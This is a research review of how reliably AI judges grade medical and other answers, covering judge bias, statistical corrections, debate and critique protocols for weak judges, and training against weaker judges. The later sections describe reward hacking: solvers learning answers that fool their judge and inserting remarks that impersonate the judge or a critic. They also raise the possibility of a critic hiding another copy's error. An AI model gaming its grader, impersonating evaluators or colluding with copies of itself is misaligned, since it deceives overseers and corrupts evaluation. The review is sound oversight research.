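*Who Judges the Judge?* (Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to compare how many of each solver's answers a judge and a physician accepted. Five models with 4 to 13 billion parameters each answered the same 100 French medical questions. One physician and five judge models then decided whether each of the 500 answers was equivalent to a reference answer. The table shows how many of each solver's 100 answers the physician and every judge except the smallest, Phi-3.5-mini, accepted, calculated from the published precision and recall.

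| Solver | Average characters per answer | Physician | Qwen3-Next-80B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 | MedGemma-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1,620 | 37 | 38 | 33 | 22 | 65 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1,853 | 35 | 29 | 26 | 10 | 48 |
| MedGemma-4B | 1,909 | 34 | 30 | 24 | 12 | 48 |
| Llama-13B, medical version | 121 | 29 | 20 | 7 | 9 | 26 |
| Qwen-4B, medical version | 296 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 20 |

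MedGemma-27B had the highest F1 of the five judges, yet it distorted the comparison between solvers most. The strongest solver, Qwen3-4B, led the medical Llama by 8 points on the physician's marks but by 39 on MedGemma-27B's. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the medical Llama slightly below the medical Qwen, although the physician had scored it 14 points above.

Qwen3-Next-80B gave Qwen3-4B a total within a point of the physician's, but only because the 13 wrong answers it accepted roughly offset the 12 right ones it rejected. It scored solvers from other model families 4 to 9 points lower than the physician did, and solvers from its own family at most 2 points lower. This may be a bias toward its own family, though the numbers are small.

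The capability gap is unlikely to explain these distortions, because all five solvers are small and the three strongest had almost the same accuracy. Answer length is a more plausible explanation, since a long answer has more room to mention what the reference contains. MedGemma-27B accepted 92 percent of Qwen3-4B's correct answers and 49 percent of its wrong ones. For Llama, whose answers were short, it accepted 55 percent of the correct answers and 14 percent of the wrong ones.

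The physician's marks are also open to question. A second clinician checked only ten of them and agreed on nine. One question asked how to perform indirect laryngoscopy, an examination of the throat, and the reference answer was a mirror with a headlamp or a flexible nasal scope. The physician accepted an answer that described using an otoscope, an instrument for looking into ears. GPT-5.1 accepted only 32 percent of the answers that the physician accepted, and some of its rejections may have been reasonable.

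Overall accuracy shows little of this. The physician rejected 70 percent of the answers, so a grader that rejected every answer would have been 70 percent accurate. GPT-5.1 reached 76.6 percent. Belmadani and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini on 184 examples, which raised its accuracy from 47.0 to 71.4 percent, only 1.4 points above that baseline.

A judge's bias can also vary by language. In *HealMed*, the HealMed Research Team (2026) had experts and a judge score the same 45 answers in each of three languages, on a scale from 1 to 5.

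| Language | Experts' average | Judge's average | Scores within one point | Concordance (1 is identical scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 3.84 | 3.85 | 95.6% | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 4.36 | 3.92 | 88.9% | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 4.68 | 3.93 | 64.4% | 0.11 |

The judge scored the answers about equally in all three languages, while the experts scored the Japanese answers much higher than the Thai ones. Each language had different experts, so the Japanese reviewers may have been more generous. The Japanese scores were also close to the maximum, which leaves little variation and lowers the concordance. But the largest disagreement in Japanese, 1.04 points, was about how well answers matched the reference, which the judge was given.

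### What a physician's explanation adds

Most of these judges had only a short reference answer. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested a fuller reference, the experts' step-by-step explanations in MedThink-Bench, the set of 500 medical questions mentioned earlier. GPT-4o-mini judged the written reasoning of twelve models with and without these explanations. With the explanations, it checked each expert step in turn to see whether the model's reasoning supported it, and the score was the share of steps supported. Without them, it estimated how many steps the question needed and how many of those the reasoning covered.

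| Grader | Lowest average score for a model | Highest average score for a model | Correlation with experts' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.453 | 0.759 | |
| Judge with explanations | 0.482 | 0.769 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Judge without explanations | 0.823 | 0.907 | 0.01 to 0.27 |

Without the explanations, the judge gave every model a high score and could hardly tell them apart. Its rank correlation with the experts was 0.06 without the explanations and 0.88 with them. This implies that it put 35 of the 66 pairs of models in the experts' order without the explanations, where guessing would get about 33, and 62 with them.

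Part of the improvement may be because deciding whether a text supports one given step is easier than inventing a list of steps and counting. The paper also describes the experts' scoring in two ways. In one passage they decide for themselves which steps are necessary, and in another they look for the steps already written down. If they used the written steps, they and the judge worked from the same checklist, which would raise their agreement.

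The explanations seem to let a weaker judge grade a stronger solver. OpenAI's o3 got 69 percent of its final answers right, the most of the twelve models, and GPT-4o-mini is almost certainly a weaker solver. When GPT-4o-mini graded o3, the experts agreed with 90 percent of the steps it credited, and it found 88 percent of the steps they credited. Very small judges were too lenient even with the explanations. Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters gave Llama-3.3-70B's reasoning average scores of 0.70 to 0.89, while larger judges gave it 0.52 to 0.55.

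This score measures how much of the experts' reasoning a model covers, not whether its final answer is correct. MedGemma-27B had the highest score although only 38 percent of its final answers were correct. The formula doesn't penalize additional false steps, and a model that reaches the right answer in fewer steps loses credit.

### Correcting a judge with physicians' labels

Researchers can also leave the judge as it is and correct its total with physicians' marks on a random sample of the solver's answers. In the method that Dorner and colleagues analyse, called prediction-powered inference, a mark is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and

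corrected accuracy = judge's average mark on the unlabelled answers + average of (physician's mark − judge's mark) on the labelled answers

Suppose a judge accepts 86.5 percent of 10,000 answers. Physicians then mark 400 more answers from the same solver, which the judge has also graded:

- both accept 300
- only the judge accepts 44
- only the physicians accept 20
- both reject 36

The judge accepted 86 percent of the sample and the physicians accepted 80 percent, so the correction is −6 points and the corrected accuracy is 80.5 percent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that such an estimate is right on average for samples of any size. A small sample only makes it less precise.

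The gain in precision can be small. In this example, the corrected figure has a standard error of 2.0 points, the same as the physicians' 80 percent on its own. The correction replaces uncertainty about how often the solver is right with uncertainty about how the judge's marks differ from the physicians', and here the two are equally large. Averaging the corrected figure and the physicians' figure with roughly equal weights lowers the standard error to 1.8 points, about what 495 physician labels would give. The judge agreed with the physicians on 84 percent of the answers, but its 10,000 grades added only about as much precision as 95 more physician labels.

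### Why the labels can at best count double

Dorner and colleagues prove that, however many answers the judge grades, it can multiply the value of the physicians' labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the physicians' marks on that solver's answers. In the example ρ² is about 0.2, so the limit is 1.25.

This formula leads to the theorem described earlier, that a judge can at best halve the number of labels needed. The theorem holds when the judge marks at least 50 percent of answers correctly but is no more accurate than the solver, because ρ² is then at most one half. The proof also assumes that each answer is marked either right or wrong, that physicians label a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased and uses only the marks, not the content of the questions.

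The condition depends on how accurately the judge grades, not how accurately it answers. On yes-or-no questions that the judge grades by its own answer, these accuracies are equal, and the theorem applies whenever the capability gap is zero or negative. A judge with a good reference answer may be much weaker at solving the questions and still grade accurately enough not to meet the condition.

An example shows why the limit is so low. Suppose a solver gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and a judge grades 900 of the 1,000 correctly, so each makes 100 mistakes. In the best case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones. Every accepted answer is then right, but half of the 200 rejected answers are wrong, and the judge's grades can't show which. The remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 without the judge, so each label counts as much as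 1.8 labels would without the judge. If the judge instead wrongly accepts 50 answers and wrongly rejects 50, each label counts as much as 1.25. If it accepts everything, it still grades 900 answers correctly, but its grades don't reduce the variance at all.

A judge more accurate than the solver can increase the labels' value further. In a version of the theorem for judges that give probabilities, a judge that makes half as many errors as the solver could multiply that value by up to 4. Real judges seldom come close to such limits. On MMLU, the factor for yes-or-no grades exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B.

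The medical results support the same conclusion. Qwen3-Next-80B had the highest correlation with the physician in the French study, 0.45, which gives a factor of 1.25. In MedQADE, if Gemini 3 Flash accepted about as many answers as the physicians did, its kappa of 0.694 corresponds to a factor of about 1.9. Gemini erred much less often there than the solvers did, so the theorem's condition did not hold. The condition would hold for a future solver that got 90 percent of the questions right, unless the judge's agreement with the physicians also rose from 87.8 percent.

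### Ways around the limit

One option is to divide the answers into groups and correct the judge's grades separately in each. In Dorner and colleagues' tests, this rarely helped more than doubling the number of labels would have when the solver was as good as the judge.

Another approach is to assume that the judge's true positive rate t and false positive rate f are known. If the judge accepts a share a of the answers, the solver's accuracy is (a − f) / (t − f), and no new labels are needed. But the rates have to be right for that solver. MedGemma-27B's rates on the medical Llama's answers were 0.55 and 0.14. It accepted 65 percent of Qwen3-4B's answers, so using the same rates for Qwen3-4B gives an accuracy of 124 percent, while the physician's figure was 37 percent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the two rates into the estimate itself and has a version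 that lets them differ between groups of answers.

Some labeling seems unavoidable when the judge only compares pairs of answers. A judge that prefers long answers gives the same verdicts as an unbiased judge would if the long answers were better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that comparisons alone can't separate the two cases, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help in 48 real sets of verdicts. The paper suggests either testing the assumed bias with a few trusted labels or showing the judge paired versions of the same answer. *LUCID* (2026) combines cheap ratings of individual reasoning steps with expert labels for some of those steps.

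Physicians' labels apply to one model's answers, so physicians must label a new sample for each new model. Their written explanations of the correct answers can be reused, and MedThink-Bench used the same 500 to grade all twelve models. But physicians can write explanations only for questions they can answer themselves.

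## Debate and critique as help for a weaker judge

When no physician can write out the right answer, a judge needs another source of help. Scalable-oversight researchers propose using other AI models, including ones as capable as the solver. They argue that a judge may recognise an error it couldn't find alone if another model points it out. A judge much weaker than the solver could then still be useful, provided it can tell real errors from invented ones.

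### Four set-ups on one question

Suppose a judge reads the radial path, which claims that the radial nerve touches the humerus at the surgical neck. The judge doesn't know where that nerve runs and is about to accept the answer.

Critique adds another model, the critic, which reads the question and the reasoning path and describes any apparent errors. It might point out that the radial nerve meets the bone along the middle of the shaft, and that the axillary nerve is the one that curls around the surgical neck. The judge reads both texts, then accepts or rejects the answer, with one claim to examine instead of a whole argument. It may have learned in training that breaks in the middle of the shaft are known for injuring the radial nerve, which supports the critic. A judge without any relevant knowledge has two contradictory claims and no way to choose between them.

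In consultancy, a model argues for an answer without an opponent, and in some versions the judge can question the model. Many experimenters assign the consultant an answer that is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. Here it would choose the radial nerve, and the judge would hear only reasons to accept that answer.

In debate, one model argues for the axillary nerve and another for the radial nerve. Each reads and replies to the other's argument, and after a fixed number of rounds the judge picks a side. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that debate relies on the hope that telling a lie is harder than refuting one. The model defending the radial nerve would have to answer the objection about the shaft or leave it unanswered in front of the judge.

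Sandwiching can test any of these methods. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes it as using a model that outperforms unaided non-experts but not experts. A person without medical training would answer the nerve question with the model's help, without consulting an anatomist. An anatomist would then mark the answer to show whether the help worked.

How impressive a result looks depends on the baseline. If a consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always agrees with it scores 50 percent. A protocol can beat that score and still do no better than deferring to a solver that is usually right. Open consultancy is a harder baseline because the solver chooses which answer to argue for, so a judge who always agrees with it is as accurate as the solver.

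### The early experiments

Some of the first evidence came from critiques of summaries. *FindTheFlaws* describes a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people who read model-written critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people working alone. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own work was also harder to critique.

Bowman and colleagues (2022) ran a sandwiching experiment in which people chatted with a model while answering questions from MMLU and questions about stories they couldn't read in full. People using the model did better than either people or the model alone, so they also did better than if they had simply accepted the model's answers. But in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that people were less likely to be right on MMLU when they exchanged more than one message with the model. Recchia and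 colleagues suspect that many people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

A person who defers to a model except when they already know the answer can do better than the model alone, even with no skill at finding errors. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and the person knows the answers to 20, of which the model gets only 10 right. If the person answers those 20 and defers on the other 80, the pair gets 80 right. The advantage disappears once the model also gets those 20 questions right.

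Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy with assigned answers, and stronger consultants made judges less accurate because the judges agreed with them more often. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story, which suggests that some of it came from the debaters supplying evidence, such as quotes. When a debater instead states an anatomical fact from memory, the judge has only the debater's word for it.

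Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave weak model judges all the information in tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic. Debate still tended to beat consultancy, but by a smaller margin, and it didn't consistently beat judges who answered the question without help. When the solver chose which side to argue, adding an opponent gave no consistent overall advantage. Recchia and colleagues report that the judges in those debates did better when the solver was wrong and worse when it was right. If the solver is usually right, such judges can easily be less accurate than judges who simply accept its answer.

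### A critic for code and logic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps. The experiments used 976 programming problems, where hidden tests determine correctness, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The judge saw the full problem and the solver's answer and marked the answer correct or incorrect. In consultancy, the solver defended its answer. In debate, another copy of the solver's model also read the answer, decided whether it agreed, and argued for its own view rather than an assigned one.

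The researchers scored the verdicts by macro-F1, which here is the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong answers. The table gives all differences in points. The critic's lead, calculated from the published error counts, is its macro-F1 minus that of a judge who saw only the answer.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Capability gap | Critic's lead over the judge | Gain from debate over consultancy |
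|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | −8.5 | +19 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | −50.0 | +16 | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | −31.7 | +12 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | −8.7 | −6 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −13.2 | +1 | −0.2 |

Debate helped in three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, which makes the range 7 to 16 points. The original prompt's instruction to distrust the solver's defence and look for a counterexample had lowered the judge's score in consultancy.

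The critic's lead over the judge at spotting errors separates the pairings where debate helped from those where it didn't. The capability gap does not, since it was −8.5 points in a pairing where debate helped a great deal and −8.7 in one where it didn't help. All the critics were better at judging answers than at producing them, but that didn't help a judge that was already as good as the critic at spotting errors.

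Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Moving from consultancy to debate cut the share of wrong answers accepted from about 61 to 33 percent for the larger Qwen judge, from 49 to 22 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 70 to 47 percent for Opus 4.5. The judges still accepted nearly all the correct answers.

Part of this improvement comes from undoing harm that consultancy had caused. Opus 4.5 accepted 40 percent of the wrong answers when it saw only the answers, and 70 percent when it also saw the solver's defence. But it also rejected 35 percent of the correct answers when it saw them alone, and almost none when it saw a critique. In the three pairings, a critique improved macro-F1 by 14 to 19 points over a judge that sees only the answer.

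### One critique and the comparison with deference

Elasky and colleagues also tried stopping the debate after the critic's opening message. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict as after a full debate 94 to 99 percent of the time, and the shorter version used about half the tokens. They conclude that a single independent critique provides most of the benefit when the aim is to label answers. Later rounds might still be useful in training, which they didn't test. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic produced no clear change with the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's score by 5.6 points.

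Their error counts also allow a comparison with simply deferring to the solver. The next table shows the solver's accuracy, followed by the accuracy of the answers the judge accepted.

| Solver and judge | Solver's accuracy | Judge sees answer only | Judge also sees one critique | Judge sees full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 80% | 90% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 79% | 87% | 88% |
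| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 61% | 71% | 76% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 83% | 81% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65% | 82% | 83% | 79% |

When judges were used to filter answers, every judge did better than simply deferring to the stronger model, even without help. A critique added 5 to 10 points in the three pairings where debate worked. These figures exclude the answers that the judges rejected.

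### Checking the critic's claim

A critic's advantage helps only if the judge examines what the critic says. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a problem that asks for a tree of n connected points whose branch sizes add up to a given total s. The solver's program reported that the task was impossible only when s was less than n. The judge traced the sample inputs, found no fault and accepted the program. The critic then pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. With three points, the total can't be below 5, but the program would try to build a tree with a total of 3. The judge worked through that case and changed its verdict.

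In a gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly warned that the program failed when n was 0. The program prints 4 for that input instead of 1. The judge rejected the objection with 99 percent confidence. Its table of checks showed the program printing 1 because of a special rule for n = 0, but the program had no such rule.

To see how typical these cases were, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own checking. In the three successful pairings, judges checked in 91 to 100 percent of the full debates. Adding a critic to consultancy lowered the rate from 82 to 31 percent in the gpt-oss pairing and from 67 to 53 percent in the smaller Qwen pairing. These judges tended to summarize what the critic said, as they would a witness's testimony. No person verified Claude's labels, so the large differences are more trustworthy than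 the exact rates.

Elasky and colleagues therefore name two conditions for success. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment can't show whether a judge that checked carefully would have gained anything from a critic no better than itself. The successful pairings also had the most capable models. The researchers caution that five pairings are too few to establish a law, though they support a hypothesis.

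Changing only the judge gives further evidence for the condition about the critic. Replacing the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the solver and critic, reduced debate's gain over consultancy from 14.0 to 3.3 points. With the simpler prompt, the gain fell to 1.9 points, small enough to be chance. After debate, the weaker judge scored 0.833 and the stronger one 0.837. Without a critic, they scored 0.661 and 0.801. The critic thus made up for nearly all of the weaker judge's disadvantage but helped the stronger judge little.

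However, the judges in the successful pairings scored within about 3 points of the critic's macro-F1, so using the critic's verdict directly would have worked about as well. The judge is useful if the critic can't be trusted, for example because it might hide an error made by another copy of itself, but the researchers didn't test deceptive critics.

The results also do not cover whether the reasoning was sound, because the judge had to decide only whether the final answer was correct. The researchers avoided mathematics for this reason. In pilot debates, critics approved solutions that reached the right number through a step nobody had verified.

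### Letting the models resolve their disagreement

A judge that can't follow a debate might do better if the models stop arguing for fixed positions. Jiang and colleagues designed a protocol in which two consultants look for the crux of their disagreement, the claim that divides them. In the anatomy example, the crux would be whether the radial nerve touches the bone at the surgical neck. After each exchange, each consultant can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

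The test used difficult multiple-choice questions and included only the 620 cases in which exactly one of the two consultants was right at the start. One pair of consultants was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, answered about 20 percent of these questions correctly on their own.

| How the answer was chosen | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average |
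|---|---|---|---|
| Judge after a debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge after separate arguments from both consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Judge after cooperative discussion | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| The better consultant's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Cooperation scored 12.9 points higher than debate on average, but debate did slightly worse than chance. One of the two consultants was always right, so choosing between their answers at random would have scored 50 percent. Accepting the better consultant's first answer, with no discussion or judge, scored higher than cooperation on average. Cooperation did better only for GLM and Kimi, by 2.7 points.

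The judge also had little influence on the result. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, adopted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. In effect, the protocol returns whatever answer the consultants agree on, even when one has persuaded the other to accept a wrong answer.

This explains why cooperation suited the weakest judges best. With the GPT-4o and Claude pair, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest group of judges but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Judges that can weigh the arguments themselves do better with debate than when the consultants settle the matter before the judge decides. The losses are relative to debate, so they don't show that cooperation made stronger judges worse than they would have been alone.

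### Debate before people and before models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared people with model judges on 100 pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology. One statement in each pair was true. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for an assigned statement in three short turns. The judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterward. The researchers balanced the human groups so that about half the people began with a false belief about the general topic. The model judges described below were given no such belief.

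| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among people who talked to a single consultant. This comparison favours debate, but the debate and consultant groups began 10 points apart, and the percentages imply only about 90 and 80 people. The difference between their final scores could be chance. Combining several people's votes after a debate, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent.

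Most of the models were already accurate on the facts, so they had less room to improve. When the researchers instructed the models to start from either a true or a false general belief, accuracy before the debate fell to about half. Debate then raised it by 7.1 points for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. The title's claim about models is therefore too broad, though Gemma's collapse shows that debate can badly mislead a weak judge.

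Carro and colleagues assigned the debaters' sides, so their main comparisons don't include deference to a debater's own answer. The table still suggests that a person who simply adopted GPT-4o's unaided answer would have been right about 86 percent of the time, compared with 57.6 percent for people who judged debates.

### When the judge already trusts the solver

In practice, a judge often knows the solver's answer and knows that the solver is usually right. Recchia and colleagues tested people who had this information on questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the solver got 75 percent of the questions right.

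In their first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after chatting with the model. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. Accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, still significantly below the model's 75 percent. People who had read both arguments scored 73 percent and the others 69, a difference that could be chance. The arguments did help when the model was wrong. In 72 conversations, people ended with the right answer although the model had initially been wrong. In 40 of these, they had drawn out contradictions or pieced together useful information. These methods may not work on a solver whose false beliefs are consistent.

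The other study gave people more time and better sources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read the model's answer and argument, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. The freelancers scored 73 percent with the list and 74 percent without it. Ten people who did the research without any AI help also averaged 73 percent.

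Doing research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. The later participants received a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this didn't prevent the effect. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who looks up the radial path's claims might take the true ones as confirmation and never check the one about the surgical neck.

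None of the protocols in the two studies had an overall advantage, and none beat deference. The researchers also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. When the AI was the stronger partner, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

### What a medical test would need

These experiments leave medicine largely untested. Elasky and colleagues used code and logic, and Carro and colleagues used general science and technology. Jiang and colleagues drew one of their question sets partly from MedQA, and a quarter of the questions in the first confirmation-bias study were about surgery. But the main results don't separate out the medical questions.

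*FindTheFlaws* supplies material for such a test. It includes 319 MedQA questions, most of them chosen because GPT-4 got them wrong, and two clinicians' comments on the model's reasoning. Another 55 questions are about surgery, and for these, two models argued for both possible answers and two doctors checked every sentence of the arguments. Researchers can use these notes to see whether a critic found the real flaw or persuaded the judge with a false objection. The judge's verdict alone doesn't show which happened, and a judge that rejects wrong answers for bad reasons may fail on other questions.

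The notes also show that medical objections can be hard to settle. The clinicians could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each MedQA question, yet on 97 of the 319 questions neither clinician chose the answer in the key. In the surgical arguments, both doctors found fault with 25 percent of the sentences, and only one doctor found fault with another 20 percent. If a critic objected to a sentence that only one doctor had faulted, the two doctors might disagree about whether the objection was right.

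Errors in the answer key can also distort the results. In an earlier programming experiment by Elasky and Nakasako, judges appeared to accept 90 percent of the wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30 percent when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced the increase to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, which had caused some valid programs to be marked wrong.

A critic's claims may also be harder to check in medicine than in programming. In the programming debates, critics wrongly objected to correct programs in 3 to 11 percent of all cases, sometimes because they misread what the program did. A careful judge can catch such a mistake by tracing the program again, but can't check a false claim about anatomy that way.

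## Training on a weaker judge's ratings, and chains of judges

When developers use ratings as training rewards, the judge's mistakes change the solver. If the judge accepts the radial path, the solver becomes more likely to write that path again and to write similar ones on other questions.

Suppose half of a solver's answers are right, 10 percent are wrong but persuasive, and 40 percent are obviously wrong. The judge accepts 90 percent of the right answers, 95 percent of the persuasive wrong ones and 20 percent of the obviously wrong ones. In each round, the developer retrains the solver to imitate its accepted answers, so each kind's new share is proportional to its old share times its acceptance rate.

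| Rounds of training | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are right | Wrong answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 50% | 35% |
| 3 | 90% | 80% | 92% |
| 20 | 92% | 63% | 95% |
| 40 | 93% | 37% | 95% |

The judge treats each kind of answer the same way throughout, but its false positive rate rises because the solver stops writing obvious errors and the remaining errors are mostly persuasive. By the third round, the false positive rate is above the true positive rate of 90 percent, and more training then lowers accuracy, just as filtering does when t is smaller than f. The judge's acceptance rate keeps rising, so the solver would appear to be improving to a developer without an answer key.

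If the judge accepted 85 percent of the persuasive wrong answers instead of 95, accuracy would keep rising. Accuracy is therefore at risk if the solver can find wrong answers that the judge rates above right ones. The judge's average false positive rate at the start of training doesn't show whether the solver can find them. Researchers call the resulting decline in accuracy over-optimisation or reward hacking.

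### A solver that overtook its judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favor. They used the true answers only to track what happened.

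The judge solved 66.7 percent of the held-out problems itself. The solver started slightly below that, soon overtook the judge and peaked at 72.6 percent, a capability gap of about −6 points. After that, the solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth both fell. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Well before the halfway point, about 90 percent of the solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic.

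Training on the weaker judge's ratings raised the solver's performance above the judge's own. But keeping that gain would have required stopping training when the solver's performance peaked, and identifying that point required an answer key.

Training a critic alongside the solver raised the peak to 74.7 percent and kept accuracy close to it for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent. The critic helped only when each critique was limited to at most 150 words. In early runs without a limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favored long arguments.

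When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, over-optimisation came sooner. This made the capability gap more negative and the judge worse at grading, so either could be the cause.

### A poor judge or a negative gap

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the two by training small solvers on school mathematics against judges of different sizes. The judges answered only yes or no, without reasoning. One judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, could solve 60.5 percent of the test problems, while the smallest solver started at 33 percent, a capability gap of about +27 points. After 150 training steps, this judge accepted nearly all of the solver's answers, up from 68 percent, but the solver's accuracy had fallen to 9 percent. A positive gap did not make the judge reliable, as was also true when GPT-4 graded mathematics problems it could solve.

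With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the same solver's accuracy was still 33 percent after 150 steps. But a judge's size didn't reliably predict how often it would accept wrong answers. Three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, ended up accepting 47, 76 and 89 percent of this solver's wrong answers.

Across 12 pairings, solvers fooled a judge less thoroughly if it had been better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training (a correlation of −0.69). The correlation with the gap between the solver's accuracy and the judge's skill at grading was −0.30, small enough to be due to chance. Wang cautions that 12 pairings can't establish that the judge's quality matters more than this gap, which also differs from the capability gap as defined here. Only one judge was smaller than its solver, and it solved nearly as many problems (58.5 percent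 against 61), so the experiment is weak evidence about judges much weaker than their solvers.

Adding other judges may not help much, because the same errors can persuade many judges. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a Qwen3 model on its own verdicts while making it answer without reasoning. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while its accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. A larger Qwen model not used in the training accepted 57 percent of the trained model's wrong answers before training and 77 percent after. Even a panel of judges from three model families, all of which had to agree, accepted 55 percent.

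When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, much as Lin and colleagues proposed, it accepted 1 percent of the wrong answers instead of 72 percent. Using those verdicts as the reward prevented the problem from developing. Because such a judge accepts only answers that match its own, its false positive rate can't exceed its error rate on the questions the solver gets wrong. That error rate was about 7 percent here because Zhou had held the solver back, so the judge could solve most of the questions the solver got wrong. If the solver were really stronger than the judge, training on such verdicts would pull it down towards the judge's answers.

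Errors without a consistent pattern seem to harm training less. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted some of the answer labels used for rewards. Qwen models still improved at mathematics, which had featured heavily in their earlier training. Llama models on mathematics and Qwen models on graph puzzles did worse once at least half of the labels were wrong. The models that coped best already wrote steps that supported their answers before this training began. A judge's errors are more dangerous than planted ones if they follow a pattern that the solver can learn.

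### A strong student and a weak teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI reported a more hopeful result in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. The larger model nearly always became more accurate than the small one.

To measure the gain, they also trained the large model on true labels, which gives a ceiling. The performance gap recovered is

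(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher's accuracy is 60 percent, the student's is 72 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 60 percent. A student that only matches its teacher recovers nothing, and one that does worse recovers a negative share.

Published figures don't all start from the same place. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45 percent of a gap, but they measure from the 72.6 percent that the solver reached with the judge alone. Measured from the judge's own 66.7 percent, training on the judge alone recovered 56 percent and debate 76 percent. (Both figures use the peak accuracy.)

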